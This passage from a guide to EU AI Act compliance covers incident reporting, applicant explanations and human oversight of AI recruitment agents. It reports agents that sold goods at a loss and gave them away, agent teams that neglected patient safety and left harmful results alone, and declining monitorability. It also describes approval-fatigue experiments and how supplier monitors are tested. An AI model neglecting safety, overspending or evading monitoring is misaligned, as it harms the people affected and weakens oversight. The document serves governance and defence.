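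A *widespread infringement* is, roughly, a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Under the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies only if the breach is also a serious incident. The date fault could easily be widespread, because the provider may have sold the same version to employers across Europe. The firm cannot know this because it sees only its own applicants, but the provider can, which is a good reason to tell the provider first.

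For deployers, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, and it considers a provider unreachable if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. Suppose the firm identifies the incident on Thursday at 9 a.m., e-mails the provider at once, and informs the distributor and the authority the same day. If the provider has not answered by Friday at 9 a.m., the firm has to take over the provider's reporting duties, and the 15 days count from Thursday. The draft leaves a blank for other situations in which a provider counts as unreachable. It also doesn't explain how a deployer without access to the model could carry out the provider's investigation.

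During that investigation, nobody should destroy evidence. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives software updates, changed settings and modified logs as examples. A provider of cloud software may want to correct the date reader for all its customers within the hour, so it should first save a copy of the faulty version. The firm should export its logs and stop any automatic deletion of them.

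Once the authority receives a report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the bodies that protect them, such as the national equality body. Under the Omnibus, a provider whose system the AI Office supervises reports to the Office instead. The new paragraph does not mention deployers' notices under Article 26(5), so a careful deployer would send them to the national authority and copy the Office.

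Other laws may require separate reports about the same event. If the package also sent applicants' files to the wrong people, the firm would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR. In sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as parts of finance, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft reporting form has a field for reports made under other laws.

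The guidance is still a draft. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue it, but the Commission didn't open a consultation until that September. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the final version had not appeared. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also lists it as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

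The reporting duty starts on 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 73, but on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems according to Latvijas Banka. The Omnibus postponed the chapter that classifies high-risk systems and sets deployers' duties, but not the chapter that contains Article 73, so the earlier date may be formally correct. However, it has little practical effect while the classification rules do not apply. The firm's own duty under Article 26(5) starts on the later date.

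### Returning data to the provider

Most of what the firm learns will not amount to an incident, but the provider may still need it. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to run *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers are one source of these data, and Article 26(5) requires them to pass on relevant information.

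A provider can find faults that no single customer would recognise. If a fault affects one application in a thousand, a firm that handles 2,400 applications a month will have two or three cases a month and will probably put them down to bad luck. A provider with 200 customers of that size will have about 480 cases a month.

The firm can send a short monthly summary with the number of applications, the overrides grouped by reason, the results of the random sample and any unexplained drift. The summary does not need names or whole CVs. For the date fault, the provider needs the date format and the value the package recorded, which the firm can supply in an invented example.

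The firm should be more careful about letting the provider train the ranker on its recruiters' overrides. If they override the package partly out of their own preferences, the next version will learn those preferences. The firm would then see fewer overrides and might think the package had improved.

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for recruitment systems begin. Since providers may not finish their plans until shortly before then, the firm could agree now on what it will report, to whom and how often.

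### Explaining a decision to an applicant

Applicants can also help find faults if they learn what the package recorded about them. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems, but people can use it only if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

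The GDPR already provides something similar for solely automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. The court said a mathematical formula would not be enough, and suggested that it might help to tell her how different personal data would have changed the outcome.

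The firm can produce that kind of explanation without access to the model. For the strong applicant ranked 2,000th, a recruiter can correct the date in a copy of her application and run the copy in the test account. If the copy ranks 150th, the date was the main reason for her low rank. This test is more reliable than the reasons the package displays.

A useful reply to the applicant would explain that the software compared her CV with the job description and recorded less than a year of experience, which placed her below the cut-off, and that a recruiter confirmed the rejection. She has worked in sales since 2019, so she would see the mistake immediately. A reply saying only that the software "considers many factors" would not help her find it.

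Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a new decision, but under the GDPR she can have the wrong date corrected and can contest the decision if it was solely automated. The firm should copy every such explanation to the overseer who watches for patterns. If 1% of rejected applicants ask for one, the overseer will see 18 a month. She cannot calculate an error rate from them, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to ask, but three complaints about dates in one month would justify searching all 1,800 rejections for the same fault.

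## Overseeing AI agents that take many steps on their own

A recruiter can review a ranking before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent acts by itself in one program after another. Suppose the firm adds an agent to its recruitment package. The agent sends letters to the applicants the recruiters rejected, writes to the other 600 applicants each month, finds free times in the interviewers' calendars and sets up the video calls.

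### What changes when the system acts

If the agent needs four actions for each rejection and twelve for each interview, it performs 14,400 actions a month, or 720 every working day. The two overseers have a combined two hours a day for individual files. They could glance at each action for ten seconds, but that would fill the two hours and leave no time to open a CV.

Some of these actions cannot be undone. A recruiter can reschedule a badly timed interview, but an applicant who has read a rejection may accept another job the same evening. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classified almost a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This average understates the risk for the firm, whose agent sends a rejection in one of every eight actions.

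The agent also needs access to several subscriptions at once, and permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. For example, an agent that can read an interviewer's calendar and write to applicants could tell a stranger that the interview has moved because of a hospital appointment. Janssen describes a more serious case, in which one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs only if information passes from the first agent to the second, and a check on single actions would miss it.

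An agent's mistakes can also add up. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who asked, and lost money over the month. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. Current models are much more capable, but even in 2025 a single discount would have looked reasonable, and the problem was visible only in the month's accounts.

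Scheduling interviews alone would probably not make the agent high-risk, but it also acts on a ranking and sends rejections, so an authority may well treat the agent and the ranker as one high-risk system. If the agent's supplier has excluded recruitment from its permitted uses, the firm could become the provider.

### Limits, approvals and stops

The firm first decides what the agent can access. If the agent logs in with a recruiter's account, it can do everything the recruiter can. A separate account with its own permissions is safer.

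| Subscription | The agent may do alone | A recruiter must approve | The agent has no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment package | Read contact details and confirmed decisions | Nothing | Ranks, CVs and interview notes |
| E-mail | Send invitations to applicants | Each day's batch of rejections | Staff mailboxes |
| Calendar | See free times; book interviews | Cancelling an interview at less than a day's notice | Titles of other appointments |
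| Video calls | Create links | Nothing | Recordings |

These limits on access work only if the software enforces them. An agent told "do not read other appointments" can still read them. In the vending machine experiment, the instruction to make a profit did not stop the agent from selling at a loss, whereas a till that rejected prices below cost would have. Tight limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. An administrator who is tired of requests may eventually give the agent access to everything.

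*Spending limits* need a total as well as a maximum per item. If the agent may pay up to €50 for an applicant's train ticket and arranges 30 interviews a day, it can spend €1,500 a day without breaking the rule. The firm can cap letters in the same way. It normally sends about 90 rejections a day, so a cap of 120 would limit the number sent if a fault marked all applicants as rejected, but it would not stop 90 letters from going to the wrong people.

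*Approval for listed actions* works only if the person approving knows enough to refuse. In this design, the recruiters have already decided on each rejection, and the approval covers only sending the letters. If the firm let the agent treat every low rank as a rejection and asked a recruiter to approve the batch, a single click would approve 90 rejections, which would probably count as solely automated decisions under data protection law.

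At a *checkpoint*, the agent stops at an agreed stage and shows what it has done and what it plans to do next. For instance, it could present the next day's letters and interviews at three o'clock each afternoon. A checkpoint depends on an accurate and complete summary. If the agent writes the summary itself and leaves out that eleven applicants asked for a different date, the recruiter will unknowingly approve a bad schedule. It is better to have ordinary software compile the summary from the calendar and the mailbox.

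Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. In Anthropic's data, its programming agent Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

*Automatic checks* can compare every action with a rule or have another AI model judge it, then alert a person if something looks wrong. A rule could flag a rejection addressed to someone who already has an interview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and their limits are poorly understood. Someone also needs to have time to respond to the alerts. If a check wrongly flags 1% of the agent's 720 daily actions, that person gets about seven false alarms a day, which is tolerable. At 10%, there would be 72, and people would soon stop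 opening them.

A *stop control* has to work in all four subscriptions and hold back e-mails that are already queued. Stopping the agent can leave a task half finished, for example when it has cancelled an interview but not yet offered the applicant another time, so the overseer needs a list of open tasks. An agent can also send 90 letters in two minutes, before anyone would notice a fault, so the firm should hold each batch for a day before it leaves. The delay does applicants little harm and gives the overseer time to stop a faulty batch.

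That leaves *inspection afterwards*, which depends on what the logs contain. Janssen would want an agent's logs to show whose authority it acted on and whether that authority was still valid. If a recruiter left the firm in October and the agent was still using her approval in December, a log that records only "permitted" would not show this. Inspection comes too late to help the applicants in that batch, but it can show the firm which limit to change.

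### How people supervise agents in practice

Most field data come from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. When Anthropic collected its figures in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could turn on automatic approval.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
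| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

"New" means fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and around ten in the second. The first figure for experienced users is for people with 750 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's request until the agent stops.

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, though the figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the software more from the start, since people who disliked it would have stopped using it. Programmers can also run the code to see if it works, but there is no equivalent test for a rejection letter.

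Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents, people appeared to be involved in 73% of actions overall, 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and found that it sometimes classified actions as involving a human when none was involved, so the percentages are upper bounds.

In August 2026 Anthropic published stronger evidence of *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention to what one approves. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. That could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on programming tasks. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous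 command, which had no effect if approved.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which an AI model examines each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The overlap matters more for a firm that wants both safeguards. The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. Adding a person to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The result might be better if people saw only a few important requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also have had more reasons to want a plan changed.

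Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify interrupting customers less. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. Among real sessions that the company's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to running systems.

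Independent researchers found a similar pattern in public software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had submitted in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

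Better agents could explain this, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They did rule out shorter submissions and more lenient reviewers as explanations. Submissions had not become shorter, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which suggests that improving agents don't explain everything. Reviewers took longer to respond, a median of 13.5 hours compared with 3.9, but this was probably because submissions waited in a queue.

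*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up study of the same data, looked for early signs of habituation in how reviewers word their comments. Its classifier had some success (an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect), but the study does not independently confirm the rise in approvals because it uses the same data.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone check long runs of approvals. The firm's two overseers could easily swap tasks every month. Long runs are harder to interpret, because if an average of 2% of the recruiters' 90 daily rejections are wrong, even a perfect overseer will find nothing to change on about one day in six. A long run is therefore a reason to reread a few files, but it doesn't prove carelessness.

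### Whether Article 14 fits agents

When an AI system produces a ranking, an overseer has a clear moment to use the powers that Article 14 requires, but an agent that takes 720 actions a day offers no such moment for most of them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on an unstated assumption that AI systems have clear boundaries and stable risks, and that its approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

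Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty as a dilemma in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. If a person checks every action, the agent saves no work, but if they watch only totals, they notice some harms only after they have happened. For example, the firm's agent might offer applicants interviews at eight in the morning because interviewers are free then. Each booking would be correct, but a recruiter might notice only after two months that applicants with small children keep withdrawing.

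Their answer is to move much of the oversight to before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, a person writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which contains rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. The agent then works within it. Afterwards the person inspects the results and revises the agenda for the next round. The firm's agenda could say:

- Offer every applicant at least three times, one of them after four in the afternoon.
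- Write only to applicants and their interviewers.
- Pass the conversation to a recruiter if an applicant mentions illness or disability, or makes a complaint.
- Stop if more than one in ten applicants declines all the times offered.

A human assistant would need less of this in writing, because she would know from working in an office why early interviews are awkward for parents, and her manager could ask whether she had understood. Baum and colleagues point out that agents have no such professional background, and that conversation does not reliably correct them.

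Article 14 gives this reply some support, because it ties oversight measures to the system's autonomy and context of use and does not require approval of each action. Anthropic, which has an obvious commercial interest, likewise urges legislators not to prescribe such approval and to ask whether people are in a position to intervene. But the Act also requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, so a firm that wrote an excellent agenda and then left the agent alone until the end of the month would not meet this requirement. Baum and colleagues accept this. They treat advance limits as an addition to intervention, since the hand-over conditions determine when a person steps in. They say only that their approach is "arguably" in line with Article 14, and no authority has decided the question.

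If authorities accept the approach, both sides will have more to do than the Act spells out.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Build permissions that the software enforces; test how reliably the agent follows written rules | Write the agenda; list the actions that need approval |
| While it works | Make hand-overs and the stop control work in every connected program | Keep someone on duty who has time to respond |
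| Afterwards | Supply logs that link each action to a rule and an approval | Inspect samples and totals; revise the agenda |

People can only write rules for what they foresee. Nobody at the firm would have thought to write a rule about early interviews before the first complaints. Baum and colleagues list four places where the process can fail: the agenda may be wrong, the software may translate it badly, the agent may not comply, or the inspection may miss the problem. The list helps identify who should have acted. If the agenda never mentioned times of day, the firm made the mistake, but if the agent ignored a rule about them, the provider has to explain why. Baum and colleagues also discuss the danger that a written agenda gives its author an illusion of control. That danger is real for a firm that never tests whether its agent follows the rules.

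They hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for the results, even if not at fault, because that person could have taken precautions. This is a moral duty to explain, separate from legal liability. In the firm, it would fall on the head of personnel if he, and not the overseer, decides what the agent may do.

British financial law has a similar effect. In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange loans or invest at speed and scale.

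### Teams of agents

Suppliers increasingly split a task among several agents, which creates a problem familiar from human organisations. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same Claude model. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers picked data for which no program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them.

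Teams of AI agents, each with one manager and eight programmers, tended to sacrifice patients' safety where a single agent would not. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A customer therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's record on another task.

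The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer harmful results. When they did find one, they were more likely to leave it alone because it lay outside their assignment. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The link was much weaker in the news task.

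Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap in the sepsis task. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined that lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Even this left the teams eight points short in the news task with one model.

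Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work, and two of the four authors work at the company. Their safety score also measures a choice between two goals, so a team that scored higher caught more sepsis but spent more money. The pattern would still matter to the firm if its supplier used one agent to read files, another to schedule and a third to write letters. The third might read "0 years" beside a long CV and send the rejection anyway, because checking experience was not its task. The firm can ask whether any one agent is both assigned and able to hold a letter because of a fault in another part of the system. Such an agent would not replace the firm's human overseer.

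### Relying on the supplier's monitoring

Many suppliers offer to monitor their agents for the customer, usually with another AI model that reads the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

A monitor that worked in spring may miss more after the supplier replaces the agent's model in autumn, even though the dashboard looks the same. A month without alerts is then weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The supplier's monitor may also not be designed to catch the errors that matter to the firm. For example, a check for stolen data or deleted files is unlikely to flag a rejection sent to the wrong applicant.

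The contract should therefore require the supplier to say what its monitor examines, when it last tested the monitor with the current model, what share of planted faults the monitor caught, and how quickly it alerts the customer. The firm can also check the monitor itself by planting a few faults in a test account, such as a rejection for an applicant whom the recruiters have accepted, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

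Some safeguards help even when monitoring misses a fault. An agent without access to staff mailboxes cannot quote from them, and holding a batch until the next day gives a recruiter time to find mistakes the monitor missed. If the supplier cannot show that its monitoring works with the current model, the firm can let the agent write the rejections and have a recruiter send them.
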